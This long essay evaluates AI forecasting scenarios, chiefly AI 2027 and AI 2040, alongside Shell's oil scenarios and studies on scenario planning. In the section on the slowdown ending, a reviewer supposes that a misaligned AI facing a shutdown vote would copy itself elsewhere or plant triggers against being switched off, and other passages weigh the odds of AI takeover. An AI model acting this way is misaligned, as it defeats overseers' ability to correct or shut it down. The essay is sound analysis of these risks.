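### Emphasis and exaggeration

People who expect a catastrophe are tempted to round its probability up, because hardly anyone acts on a 10% risk described in careful prose and too much worry seems far less harmful than too little. In the comments on titotal's critique, one reader said the forecast had at least been "good propaganda". Another replied that people with real reasons for believing something shouldn't need to exaggerate.

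In that discussion, Lifland agreed that the forecast could mislead because it didn't state prominently how far it relied on intuitive guesses, and he was considering a disclaimer. He hesitated because he feared it would lead outsiders to dismiss work he considered informative, and he admitted that this might be motivated reasoning. The group later added a notice that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". The first reader had already warned that a critic who exposed a missing caveat would do more damage than the caveat itself.

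A better objection than the practical one is that the flood forecaster who announces 100% to keep the town dry has taken a decision away from the town, which might have had other uses for the money. Even Hans Jonas's advice to give the bad prognosis more weight than the good one is about how to act on a probability, so people need the right number to follow it.

Describing an unlikely outcome in detail need not mislead readers. A fire-safety leaflet describes a fire, although most houses never have one. An author may likewise spend fifty pages on a branch with a 10% chance, provided that readers can find that probability. A commenter under *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, who had helped to make many of the choices in *AI 2027*, described the aim as a presentation that would be compelling only if its claims were true. That is a good standard, but a skilled storyteller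 can make a false claim just as gripping, so readers need signs other than vividness to judge whether the claims are true.

These suggest honest emphasis:

- **Published probabilities, including unwelcome ones.** The *AI 2027* forecast showed three separate distributions for the superhuman coder, one of them with a median of 2032.
- **Errors disclosed without compulsion.** The group paid $500 each to titotal and Johnson. It also reported the logarithm mistake, which it had found itself.
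- **Dated revisions in both directions, with reasons.** The forecasts moved later in 2025. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) they moved earlier, with Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding going from late 2029 to mid-2028 after strong results from new models. Someone adjusting numbers for effect would have had little reason to publish the later dates.

And these suggest a misreported probability:

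- **A public number that differs from the private one.** The year in the title of *AI 2027*, a mode that many readers took for a median, comes close to this.
- **A picture more precise than the calculation behind it.** The drawn curve is a clear example, even if nobody meant to deceive.
- **Caveats left out because they would weaken the effect.** Lifland's hesitation over the disclaimer was a step in this direction.
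- **Changes that nobody announces.** Lifland put an updated model with later dates on the website in 2025 without saying so, and apologised after titotal noticed.

On this evidence, the group was careless with its presentation in several places but doesn't seem to have misreported what it believed. Its confidence could still be inflated. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo took some extra confidence from three methods of dating full coding automation that gave nearly the same answer. But the same person had chosen the inputs for all three. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing, but they concede in a footnote that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The three answers therefore amount to rather less than three independent pieces of evidence.

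## Testing whether the way out would work

An author can state every probability honestly and still write a poor warning, because the way out in the story might not work. Readers who want to prevent the disaster need to know who could change what happens, when, and why they would. The last question is the hardest, since an author can make any president or company in the story do the right thing.

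### What happens next?

AI Futures Project proposed a way to catch this in 2025, in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. An author takes a policy, tries to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, and keeps asking two questions: what happens next, and is the world in equilibrium? In equilibrium, all the actors have already done whatever best serves their interests, given what the others are doing and the limits they face. If someone would gain by breaking away from the plan, the author has to write that into the story or explain why it doesn't happen. (Scenario planning, an older practice, prepares for several futures, while this test tries to break one plan.)

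Some proposals contain almost no detail. Anyone writing a story about "democratic, multinational development of AGI" has to decide which countries take part, who votes, and what the losers of a vote do next. Other proposals rely on a bad analogy, such as retraining workers because governments did so after earlier waves of automation. If AI can do all office work, the retrained workers will move into manual jobs, and the plan's success will depend on how soon automated researchers solve robotics.

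Plans to beat China to AGI often don't say what should happen afterwards. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, asks what America would do if it won by a year. China would probably declare an emergency and start catching up. America could sabotage the Chinese programme, sell China the technology, or just enjoy a year of fast growth, but a proposal that doesn't say what America would do isn't yet a plan.

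A policy can also miss the hard part of the problem. Suppose Congress makes AI companies pay for the damage their systems do, and events go as they do in *AI 2027*. In late 2027 OpenBrain has to choose between using an AI it doesn't trust and handing the lead to a Chinese rival two months behind. The liability law may have stopped some risky products earlier, but it hardly helps here. Its supporters can reply that they meant it for a different danger, such as criminals misusing AI. The group accepts that reply, but suggests asking how much the main story has to change before a small policy makes a difference.

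The group's best example of an inconsistency comes from its own drafts. While writing what became *AI 2040*, it wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder. Then it noticed neither country could reliably check the other's compliance, because much of the technology for that didn't exist. So it added a crash programme, "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", earlier in the story, and changed what it wanted governments to do now.

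That repair makes sense outside the story too. Harack (2025) argues in *Verification for International AI Governance* that near-term research and policy can make later agreements easier by reducing the costs and security worries that come with inspections. But a government would need money, engineers and probably several years to carry out a crash programme that an author can add in a sentence.

The group compares its test to asking a construction firm for a blueprint. A good blueprint isn't enough to win the contract, but the client should worry if there isn't one. The group also acknowledges four drawbacks of detailed stories. They invite false confidence and quarrels over incidental details. A busy official can skim a list of principles much faster than a story. Authors may also become so attached to one future that their policy works only there. The group considers this attachment perhaps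 the biggest risk, and recommends policies that would also work in many other plausible worlds.

A reader of the post objected that the equilibrium question fails when leaders act on ego or whim, and cited American tariffs and export controls. The group does allow for actors who fail to serve their own interests, as long as the author gives the reason. But an author who can explain a foolish move can also explain an implausibly wise one. It helps to check whether people depart from their incentives only when that helps the plan. If so, the author has probably assumed that the plan would work.

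### The slowdown ending of AI 2027

MIRI's reviewer, writing in a personal capacity, found "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" in the ending where the committee votes to stop using Agent-4. Several of the reviewer's objections are essentially questions about what happens next.

The first concerns Agent-4. In *AI 2027* it has the wrong goals but doesn't try to escape its data centre, and *AI 2027* asks, "why would it?" The reviewer answers that the slowdown ending gives it a reason. A model like Agent-4 will have read *AI 2027*, so it will know that a committee might shut it down. It would copy itself elsewhere, or set up something that is triggered if people switch it off. Escaping is risky because researchers might notice, and in the race ending Agent-4 wins by staying put. But an AI whose survival depends on a 6–4 vote has strong reasons to prepare for losing that vote.

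The reviewer also doubts that Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would take the danger so seriously. Leaders used to managing people would probably ask for better oversight, but the story works only if they accept that engineers must build a different kind of mind. If one country stopped and rolled back its models, the other would overtake it. If both stopped, enthusiasts would take models to third countries. The reviewer also expects both governments to cheat, and finds it hard to believe that the 2028 American election would pass without a partisan fight over AI.

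These are one writer's guesses about politics and may be too gloomy, but the group's own odds for this path are also poor. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultant's guide to the sequel and its supplements, describes an alternative called Plan C, in which the leading company spends part of its lead on safety. The sequel refers readers to the slowdown ending for what happens under Plan C. It calls Plan C "better than Plan D, but still a bad plan", Plan D being a race at nearly full speed. Larsen and Kokotajlo put the chance that misaligned AI takes over under Plan C at roughly 70%, Lifland and Dean at about half, Halstead at about a third and Greenblatt at about 20%. So the slowdown ending describes one of the cases in which a very risky plan succeeds.

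Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raised a different objection in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). In the scenario, the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are, although people can cure cancer and even ageing by 2029.

He works through the biological attack that finishes the race ending. Better ventilation and ultraviolet light might cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, quick tests so that people know when to quarantine by a factor of 3, and simple boosts to the immune system by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. Measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, passes from each patient to perhaps 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune. Dividing that number by 18 would bring it to about one or lower, and outbreaks would die out.

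A designed weapon would be harder to stop. The threefold gain depends on people learning they are infected, and the AI in the story picks weapons that spread quietly. Without that gain the factor is only six. Buterin is counting on sensors that detect unfamiliar viruses in the environment to close this gap. He claims only that an attack with a high chance of partly failing might deter an AI that already holds a strong position, not that people would win such a war.

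His argument requires that the leading AI does not control the people or machines that provide physical security, cannot hack everyone's defences at once, and does not dominate the flow of information so completely that nobody bothers to resist. In the race ending, the AI has already won the American government's trust, so the first and third conditions have probably failed before the attack begins.

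Buterin's argument is also stronger if other AIs stay close behind the leader. According to Hamamoto, the leading companies have turned out to be zero to two months apart, not three to nine months as in *AI 2027*. But if research runs fifty times faster than normal, a two-month lead equals about eight years of ordinary progress. Buterin says his case gets stronger the longer superhuman AI takes to arrive, but the group's forecasts have moved back towards 2027 since he wrote.

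His argument about the way out is stronger. Even if the slowdown succeeds, everyone's survival depends on a single superintelligent system staying loyal, and it isn't clear how people would ever stop depending on it. He would rather treat the leading AI's power over everyone else as a "knob" that people can turn by spreading defensive technology and access to AI, and by regulating the most advanced hardware through a treaty.

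### The deal in AI 2040

*AI 2040* goes some way towards meeting these objections, because under its deal dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. As Hamamoto tells it, Beijing accepts the American proposal in 2029, since it already fears unrest, job losses, rogue AI and what an American superintelligence might do to China. The first year is deliberately crude. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare their big purchases and sales, each country inspects the other's sites, and both stop new training while continuing to run existing models. By the end of the year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power. (The 98.5% of existing chips that the governments could track down is Alexander's figure, from his introduction to the plan.)

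Later each country builds new data centres where the other could seize them, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, each would destroy its own machines before the rival could take them, so a country that defected would lose its hardware. Here the authors did ask what a government would do if it wanted to cheat.

AI Futures Project's case is less convincing on secret projects. The group puts the chance that a covert project would stay hidden and move fast enough to win at under 10%, and concludes that cheating wouldn't be worthwhile. A reader replied that China could gain by signing and cheating even if the project never won, because the deal would slow America down. The 10% estimate doesn't rule this out, since it covers only outright victory. The group would also need to show what China would lose if inspectors found the project.

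Lifland estimated how each plan would turn out if the United States attempted it from early 2029. The table gives his medians and the odds that five of the authors gave for each plan happening, all as Hamamoto reports them.

| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI able to take over | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Authors' odds of the plan happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
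| A: verified deal with China | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China to gain time | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company spends some of its lead | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, though he is confident that Plan A is much better than the others here. The 3–15% is the chance of getting the plan at all, while the 5–20% that the authors gave Rodriguez and Cox was the chance of getting anything like it. Neither estimate covers whether the plan would last. Friedman's critical newsletter essay, *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, cites the group's own estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the agreement collapses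 or becomes seriously impaired within ten years.

The estimated 48% chance that a deal fails within ten years is hard to reconcile with the estimated 72% chance that Plan A avoids a takeover. Even if every deal that lasted ten years avoided a takeover, those deals would account for only 52 of the 72 points. The other 20 would have to come from deals that failed, so at least 42% of those would also have to avoid a takeover, compared with 25% under a plain race. The two estimates may rest on different assumptions, and an impaired deal could still do some good. But the case for Plan A seems to depend heavily on how much people learn about safety before the deal breaks down.

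The group's argument against a complete shutdown of frontier AI development, its Plan S, raises the same issue. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, which quotes the scenario, the group thinks even a well-run shutdown "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so" into another race. But the group also gives Plan A about an even chance of failing, or nearly failing, in the same period. It favors Plan A because researchers would keep working on better models, and so would know more about making AI safe when the race restarted. Readers who doubt that this extra knowledge would be worth much have reason to prefer the shutdown.

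According to Hamamoto, Alexander also sees collapse as the biggest risk. The arms-control treaties START and New START held for decades, but Russia suspended New START in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

Plan A can be good advice even if it is unlikely to be adopted. On Lifland's numbers, replacing a race with Plan A raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by 47 percentage points, while replacing it with domestic regulation alone raises it by 20. Campaigning for Plan A is therefore the better use of an hour only if it raises that plan's chances of adoption at least 43% as much as campaigning for domestic regulation would raise regulation's chances.

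The harder criticism is that the authors assumed the political change their plan depends on. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend". It is reasonable to assume this when testing whether the plan would work once adopted, but the test can't show that anybody would adopt it. The assumption also sets aside the equilibrium question for the American government, which has to move first.

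Friedman thinks the bargain itself is the problem. Plan A gives China access to algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier, which is why Beijing might sign and why Washington might refuse. A deal that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Both governments could fear rogue AI and still find no terms they would both accept. Giving up the lead would seem a small sacrifice to American leaders who believed, as Lifland does, that racing carries a 75% chance of takeover, but it would probably seem absurd to leaders who put the chance at 5%. So the plan needs leaders in both capitals to accept something close to the group's estimate, and Friedman doubts that more information would persuade China's.

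He also complains that the plan gives each country the other's strengths, with America suddenly commanding its industry as China does, despite its courts, Congress and private ownership, and China becoming as open to auditors as America. The plan requires inspectors to account for about 99% of the world's AI computing power within roughly three years, although by the group's own assessment much of the core work on verification is behind schedule or hasn't begun. He thinks valuable data centres that either side could quickly destroy might tempt someone to strike first in a crisis.

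Others found gaps in the story itself by asking what would happen next. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls the plan "only half of a deal", because it explains in detail how governments would see all the computing power but gives no procedures for making decisions. A reader of AI Futures Project's launch post wondered why no president in the story takes over the AI companies, given how unpopular the companies are.

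The dates are a bigger weakness, and critics have paid them less attention. The deal begins in 2029, in a story where superintelligence would otherwise arrive around 2030. But Hamamoto reports that Kokotajlo, testifying to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, gave about a 50% chance that AI companies would have automated the whole research process by the end of 2028. By that estimate, the deal has about a 50% chance of coming too late. The plan works only if the group's fast forecasts are wrong, so it suffers from the anchoring the group warned about.

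The group has begun to adjust. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he may regret writing a scenario in which nothing important happens before the deal with China, because serious domestic regulation might be easier to pass and would make a deal more likely. In August 2026 the group suggested several domestic measures, such as requiring companies to use a minimum share of their computing power for outside customers and transparent safety work, or letting them automate research only with models at least nine months old. Friedman would also begin with smaller steps, including limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse.

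There are some signs of the political will the plan assumes. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called in July 2026 for the government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. Kokotajlo found this very encouraging, and said OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it. But signing a letter takes little effort, and the signatories don't negotiate with Beijing. Funding for verification research, a law requiring companies to declare their chips, or a trial inspection of a single data centre would be much stronger evidence. If by the end of 2028 no government has tested a way to confirm that a data centre isn't training new models, the deal's first year can't go as planned.

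### Should the disaster look certain?

Showing readers a way out could weaken a warning by letting them relax. The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy takes this worry furthest in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, where he argues that people often know about a danger without believing in it, and will believe in it only once they see it as part of a fixed future.

He borrows a version of the flood story from the philosopher Günther Anders. Noah, tired of warnings that everyone ignores, dresses as a mourner and tells a crowd that many people have died. When they ask who, he says that they are the dead, and that it happened tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to his workshop and offers to help build an ark, "so that it may become false".

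*Diabolical Diagramming* (2022), a philosophy article on Dupuy, explains his theory through the story of the prophet Jonah. God orders Jonah to announce that Nineveh will fall in forty days. The people repent and God spares them, so the prophecy doesn't come true. On Dupuy's reading, Jonah had run away at first because he foresaw this. In the ordinary view of time, which the article calls branching time, the future holds many paths, and people can always hope they are on a safe one. In Dupuy's alternative, "projected time", people treat the future as fixed while still acting in the present.

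This sounds contradictory. Dupuy's solution is to treat a moment after the disaster as fixed, rather than the disaster itself. Suppose a prophet says in January that by the end of December the flood will necessarily have happened. For Dupuy, the statement can be true all year and become false only when December ends without a flood. If the disaster itself were fixed, he argues, avoiding it would be a contradiction, and people might decide that nothing they did would matter.

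Dupuy's theory isn't much help to a forecaster, because he requires a theory of time to be consistent and useful, but not true. A forecaster who gives a catastrophe a 50% chance can't honestly announce it as certain. Dupuy concedes that a doomsayer can succeed "too well", so that people lose sight of the aim of preventing the disaster. *Diabolical Diagramming* adds that everyone has to coordinate around the same vision of the future, while powerful interests profit from the present course. People who notice this may give up.

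Saffron Huang, who works at Anthropic according to the blog post *Hyperstition*, thinks *AI 2027* makes frightening outcomes more likely by making them "seem unavoidable" and "burying leverage points for action".

Anyone can check the first part of her complaint against the text, and it is about half right. The authors wrote a second ending, which makes doom look avoidable. But the only fork the story marks is a vote by a ten-person committee in October 2027, after Chinese spies have stolen an earlier model. A voter, a legislator or an engineer at another company would learn little from it about what to do in 2025 or 2026. *AI 2040* does better because it gives a president five options and compares them, though almost everything depends on that one person.

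Her second claim, that the presentation makes the bad outcome more likely, needs evidence about readers, and she gives none in the quoted passage. MIRI's reviewer shares some of the worry and thinks it's important not to assume that countries must race or can't make binding agreements. But the reviewer believes that forecasters should tell the truth, and that people need to understand why racing is a bad strategy before they can agree to stop.

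Dupuy argues from parables, and even these don't show that certainty of disaster is enough. The carpenter had an ark to build, and the people of Nineveh knew how to repent and had forty days to do it. In both stories the listeners believed the disaster was coming and had something definite to do about it. On that reading, Dupuy and Huang each describe half of what a warning needs.

To test the two claims against each other, researchers could randomly assign readers to one of three versions of the same story: one in which the catastrophe simply happens, one that gives the authors' real probabilities, and one that adds a list of decisions to those probabilities, each with a date and the name of whoever makes it. They could then ask readers how likely the catastrophe seemed and whether anyone could prevent it, and offer them a chance to do something that takes time or money. Dupuy's view suggests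 that the first group would do the most, and Huang's that it would do the least. If the first group felt the most alarm but did the least, the result would support Dupuy on belief and Huang on action.

Legislative staff and company employees would be better subjects for this test than the general public, because in both AI scenarios a few officials and executives make the decisions that matter.

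## Judging usefulness by the decisions it improves

A scenario can get most of its dates wrong and still be useful if it leads a reader to make a better decision. Scenario planners, who have written alternative futures for governments and companies since the 1950s, mostly judge their work this way. The standard suits warning scenarios because it doesn't require the disaster to happen, but it is easy to abuse, since an author can claim that almost any text influenced somebody.

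### What Shell's planners wanted

The standard owes a lot to Pierre Wack, who led the scenario team at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell from 1971 to 1981. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, recalls that his team first tried to write scenarios it wouldn't be ashamed of when it later compared them with reality. The team then gave up that aim and tried to change how managers pictured the world when they made decisions.

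He changed his mind because the early work had failed. In 1971 the team gave Shell's top managers four futures with different growth rates and oil prices. The managers found them reasonable but didn't know how to use them. So the planners studied what each oil-producing country wanted. Saudi Arabia had vast reserves but couldn't usefully spend much more money. Iran could spend the money, but its reserves would soon start to shrink. No country had both ample reserves and ample use for the revenue, so none had a reason to pump as much oil as Shell's forecasts required.

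In September 1972 the team presented two groups of scenarios. In the first, the oil supply was disrupted around 1975 and prices jumped. The second described what would have to happen for business to carry on as usual, and one version needed three "miracles". Explorers would have to make huge finds in every oil region at once, producing countries would have to drain their reserves to suit their customers, and no war or accident could interrupt supply. Shell's own explorers put the chance of finding enough oil at about 30% for each region. If there were five regions and the finds were independent, the chance of success in all five would be 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. Managers had thought of business as usual as the cautious assumption, but it depended on many things all going right.

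By 1973 Shell's planners considered the disruption certain and were unsure only of its date. They also wrote two "phantom" scenarios that they didn't believe, one with the disruption coming five years late and the other fifteen. These let Shell estimate how much it would regret having prepared too early.

### How much credit the scenarios deserve

The Arab oil embargo began in October 1973. According to *The man who saw the future*, Art Kleiner's profile of Wack in strategy+business, the price of oil rose from $2 a barrel to $13 by 1975. Shell (2013) counts the episode as a "scenario success" in an anniversary booklet, and it has become the standard example used to promote scenario planning.

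Some of the claim holds up. Michael Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, has gone back to the original documents. He writes in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022) that in their January 1973 book, the planners expected sudden changes in oil prices and supply before 1980, and that a May 1973 paper urged governments to pay attention. Kleiner reports that Shell had begun to cut waste before the crisis. Forbes had called Shell the "Ugly Sister" of the oil industry in the late 1960s, and Shell became one of the two strongest oil companies, along with Exxon.

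But the planners expected the disruption two years later than it came, and the highest price in the January 1973 book was $6.15. Wack himself found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the 1972 scenarios. He writes that the events of October convinced the rest, but by then nobody needed a scenario. Wack and Jefferson also disagree about when the most famous image, of a canoeist hearing rapids around the bend, was introduced. Wack puts it in the 1973 scenarios, while Jefferson says a colleague came up with "the Rapids" for a book issued in October 1974, a year after the embargo began.

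Shell's planners weren't alone in seeing trouble ahead. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a critical history that draws on the company's scenario archives, mentions a BP study that foresaw OPEC, the oil producers' organisation, limiting supply. Kleiner writes that everybody in the industry knew the old arrangement was ending and nobody was prepared to do anything about it. If he is right, Shell's advantage lay in acting on common knowledge, though Exxon also did well without Wack's team.

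The scenarios also contributed to a bad decision. In 1971 the planners had reasoned that higher oil prices would favour coal and nuclear power. In 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, which was developing a new kind of nuclear reactor. Shell later concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices, and Gulf bought out Shell's share in 1981. Jimmy Davidson, Shell's head of planning at the time, recalled that the scenario work "resulted directly" in the coal and nuclear investments. According to Jefferson, some people had already seen in 1971 that nuclear plants took too long to build.

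The evidence suggests that the scenarios helped some managers react faster in 1973, but it doesn't show that they caused Shell's rise. The nuclear purchase is a reminder that a scenario can change a decision for the worse.

### Plausible or probable

Planners distinguish *exploratory* scenarios, which start from the present and describe where events could lead, from *normative* scenarios, which start from a future the author wants and describe how to reach it. The race ending of *AI 2027* is exploratory, while *AI 2040* is normative. One fair test of *AI 2040* is whether an official who wanted its treaty would know what to do next after reading it.

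*Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), a history of the Shell team by two former employees, describes three schools of scenario planning. American planners came to attach probabilities to their scenarios, and French planners concentrated on what ought to happen. Shell's team did neither and asked only that a scenario be plausible. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) gives the official version, that scenarios are not "projections, predictions, or preferences".

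The case against giving scenarios probabilities is mostly about how people use them. Managers who see 60% beside one future tend to plan for that one and forget the others. The figures are also guesses, but numbers make them look like measurements. In a warning, some of the events also depend on the reader. A president gains little from hearing that there is a 40% chance she will choose to race. She needs the odds of each outcome if she races and if she doesn't.

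The case for assigning probabilities to scenarios is that plausibility alone rules out too few of them. Wack at first let his team consider any logically possible future, but dropped that rule because it produced too many scenarios. His team also relied on probabilities when it persuaded managers to abandon business as usual, by showing that this would require three unlikely miracles. Anyone choosing which precaution to spend money on is already weighing the dangers, so it seems better to write the weights down.

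Climate researchers took that step early. In *Representing uncertainty in climate change scenarios*, New and Hulme (2000) ran simulations that varied future emissions and the climate's sensitivity to them, which gave a spread of results instead of a few separate futures. The spread is only as good as the input ranges, as critics of the *AI 2027* timelines model showed.

### What counts as success

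Hulme and Dessai (2008), in *Predicting, deciding, learning*, set three tests for Britain's national climate scenarios: whether the future turned out as the scenarios described, whether they led to good decisions, and whether people learned from them.

A companion study, *How do UK climate scenarios compare with recent observations?* (Dessai and Hulme, 2008), applied the first test to four generations of scenarios. Central England had warmed faster than most of them projected, particularly in summer. An engineer who had used the figures to design a hospital's cooling would have provided too little, so the bad prediction would have led to a bad decision. Shell got the date and the price wrong, but a manager deciding whether to order more tankers needed to know only the direction of change. When part of a scenario turns out to be wrong, it is worth asking whether anyone's decision depended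 on it.

Hulme and Dessai also distinguish a scenario as a product, the finished text, from the process of making it. People who help build a scenario may learn a lot even if the text is poor. Someone who played the American president in a tabletop exercise for *AI 2027* may have learned more than most of its readers. But evidence about players doesn't show what readers learned.

A second set of criteria comes from David Cash and colleagues (2003), who studied why people act on some scientific advice and ignore the rest. They found that the advice has to be salient, credible and legitimate in the eyes of the people it is meant for, and that efforts to improve one of these can damage the others. Each gives a reader something to ask about an AI scenario:

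- *Salience* means relevance to a choice someone faces. Which decision does the story bear on, and does it reach the person responsible in time?
- *Credibility* means sound evidence and argument. Would a specialist who dislikes the conclusion accept the data and the steps?
- *Legitimacy* means fair treatment of people with other interests and values. Who had a say in the story, and who stands to gain if others believe it?

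*AI 2027* does well on salience for a security chief at a leading AI company but badly for a minister in Lisbon, because the story gives a minister there nothing to decide. Its credibility is better in one respect than its errors suggest, because it came with enough published detail for outsiders to find them. Legitimacy is its weakest point. Many people commented on drafts, but one American committee makes the key decision in the story, and most of the world has no say in it.

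Shell's scenarios show why it matters who gains from a scenario. According to *Ghost in a Shell*, the company passed its early scenarios to British and American policymakers to alert them to the threat from OPEC, and its planners saw scenarios as a way to "cultivate good relations with governments". The warning about oil was largely right, but it came from a company with a great deal to lose if governments sided with the producers. If an AI company writes scenarios about the need for more AI, readers should treat them with the same caution.

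### Experiments on scenario planning

Nobody can rerun the 1970s without Wack's scenarios, so experiments are the obvious way to find out whether scenarios improve judgement. When Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues searched for such experiments for *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014), they found only three, all with students.

In a study by Paul Schoemaker (1993), MBA students forecast quantities such as a company's profit margin and gave a range for each, then widened their ranges after working with scenarios. People's ranges are usually too narrow, so this looks like an improvement, but the study had no control group, and the students might have widened them after any hour of extra thought. Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek (1996) did use a control group, and found that psychology undergraduates who read one or more scenarios became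 more confident, not less, in their 50-year forecasts of things like world population.

Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. For example, people may prefer a treatment that saves 200 of 600 patients to one that lets 400 die. Scenario planning reduced the bias and improved decision quality more than traditional strategy tools did. However, as Phadnis and colleagues point out, the students rated the quality of their own decisions.

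Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi then tried it with experts. *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* (2016) describes their day-long workshops at three American transport agencies, which planned to use the results. Executives and government planners judged real proposals for roads, railways and ports over a 30-year horizon. Each expert gave an opinion on the proposals beforehand. In the first two workshops, they gave another after a morning working with one scenario, and a third after an afternoon comparing all the scenarios.

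At the second workshop, held at a port, experts changed 71% of 404 judgements during the morning, and the changes tended to follow what happened in their group's scenario. When experts changed their minds about a proposal their group had found useful in its scenario, 63% of the changes were in the proposal's favour, compared with 47% of changes overall. For proposals the group had found wasteful, 69% of the changes were against, compared with 53% overall. Experts who had been certain beforehand changed only 37% of their judgements. Average confidence was 81.1% at the start and 81.4% after the afternoon, so seeing several scenarios hadn't made people more or less confident overall.

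In the third workshop, 27 experts at a federal agency chose among strategies for 13 kinds of infrastructure. The share of answers favouring the least flexible strategy, which was to commit to specific projects, fell from 65% to 50%. Support for one of the more flexible strategies rose from 12% to 23%.

The agencies needed everyone's advice, so the researchers couldn't keep a control group. The experts weren't accountable for their recommendations, and nobody checked whether their new opinions lasted. The questionnaire also told them how flexible each strategy was, so some may have guessed which answer the workshop was steering them to. The significance tests treat the 351 pairs of answers as separate observations, although they came from 27 people, so the result is less certain than reported. More importantly, the studies measured whether judgements changed, and it will be decades before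 anyone knows whether the changes were improvements.

A business simulation game can test more quickly whether scenarios improve decisions. In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, players had to abandon a strategy that had stopped working, and those who analysed several scenarios were better at switching. The benefit depended on how well they had been doing before. But the game rewarded switching, and the same exercise might only unsettle a company whose strategy is still sound.

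These studies suggest it is too early to join in the enthusiasm for scenario planning, but the morning at the port did produce a real and slightly worrying finding. People who spend a few hours imagining a single future start to favour whatever would work well in it, whether or not that future is likely.

### One story or several

The closest comparison to the single story of *AI 2027* is *The future of AI*, five scenarios that the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, published for policymakers in July 2025. The scenarios differ in whether AI-automated research produces fast progress and in whether one actor or many control the technology. Each has two endings, and the ten futures range from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion.

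CFG began with 25 factors that could change high-stakes decisions and cut them to nine by dropping those that were mainly causes or consequences of others. It turned each remaining factor into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold. Nine such questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of answers. CFG then removed combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. The four exclusions it describes would leave 210 combinations, so the team relied mostly on judgement to narrow them further.

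CFG left out futures in which powerful open-weight models (models anyone can download) are available but aren't misused on a large scale, which is odd for a planning tool. It explains that it did so because these futures are less relevant to policy, not because they are unlikely. But a minister deciding whether to restrict open-weight models needs to see the futures in which they do no great harm, because a restriction would be a mistake there.

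People can also misuse sets of scenarios. Wilkinson and Kupers report that when Shell offered three, managers tended to pick the middle one as a best guess, and from 1989 Shell normally offered two. Kleiner wrote four scenarios for an internet company at the height of the dot-com boom. Three were optimistic, and in the fourth, "Gruel", investors stopped funding internet start-ups. He couldn't get his clients to take it seriously, and the company no longer exists.

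### A worked choice

Suppose that in July 2025 an American senator has to decide whether to support a law that would make leading AI companies protect their models' weights from foreign governments. We can see what each kind of document adds by comparing how the law would work out in *AI 2027* and in three of CFG's futures.

| Future | What happens to the leading models | What the law would do |
|---|---|---|
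| *AI 2027* | Chinese spies steal the leader's weights in February 2027 | Could prevent the theft, if companies comply in time |
| CFG's "Plateau", first ending | Progress stalls and people run small, cheap models on their own devices | Costs money and protects little |
| CFG's "Plateau", second ending | Rivals hire away researchers who know the secrets, and another company publishes a powerful model | Stops neither leak, because nobody steals the weights |
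| CFG's "Big AI" | A few companies with closed models dominate the market | Protects the weights, but may shut out smaller rivals that can't afford to comply |

The single story in *AI 2027* gives the senator a deadline. The theft comes 19 months after July 2025 and the superhuman coder a month later, so a law that needed two years to take effect would come too late. None of the CFG futures in the table conveys that urgency, but they show her two leaks that the law would miss and a harm to competition that *AI 2027* gives her no reason to think about. They are less help on theft itself. CFG included security at AI companies in its list of 25 factors, but defined it as protection against thieves who aren't governments, and then dropped it when narrowing the list to nine.

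Neither document tells her what to do. For that she needs to say how bad each mistake would be and how likely the race is. Suppose she considers three options and scores the losses like this:

| Option | Loss if the race and the theft attempt come | Loss if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the law now | 15 | 15 |
| Write the standard now and make it binding later | 40 | 3 |
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 |

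If *p* is the chance of the race and the theft attempt, the expected loss is 15 for passing the law now, 3 + 37*p* for writing the standard and waiting, and 100*p* for doing nothing. Doing nothing is best when *p* is below about 5%, since 100*p* = 3 + 37*p* at *p* = 3/63. Passing the law now is best when *p* is above about 32%, since 3 + 37*p* = 15 at *p* = 12/37. Writing the standard and waiting is best in between.

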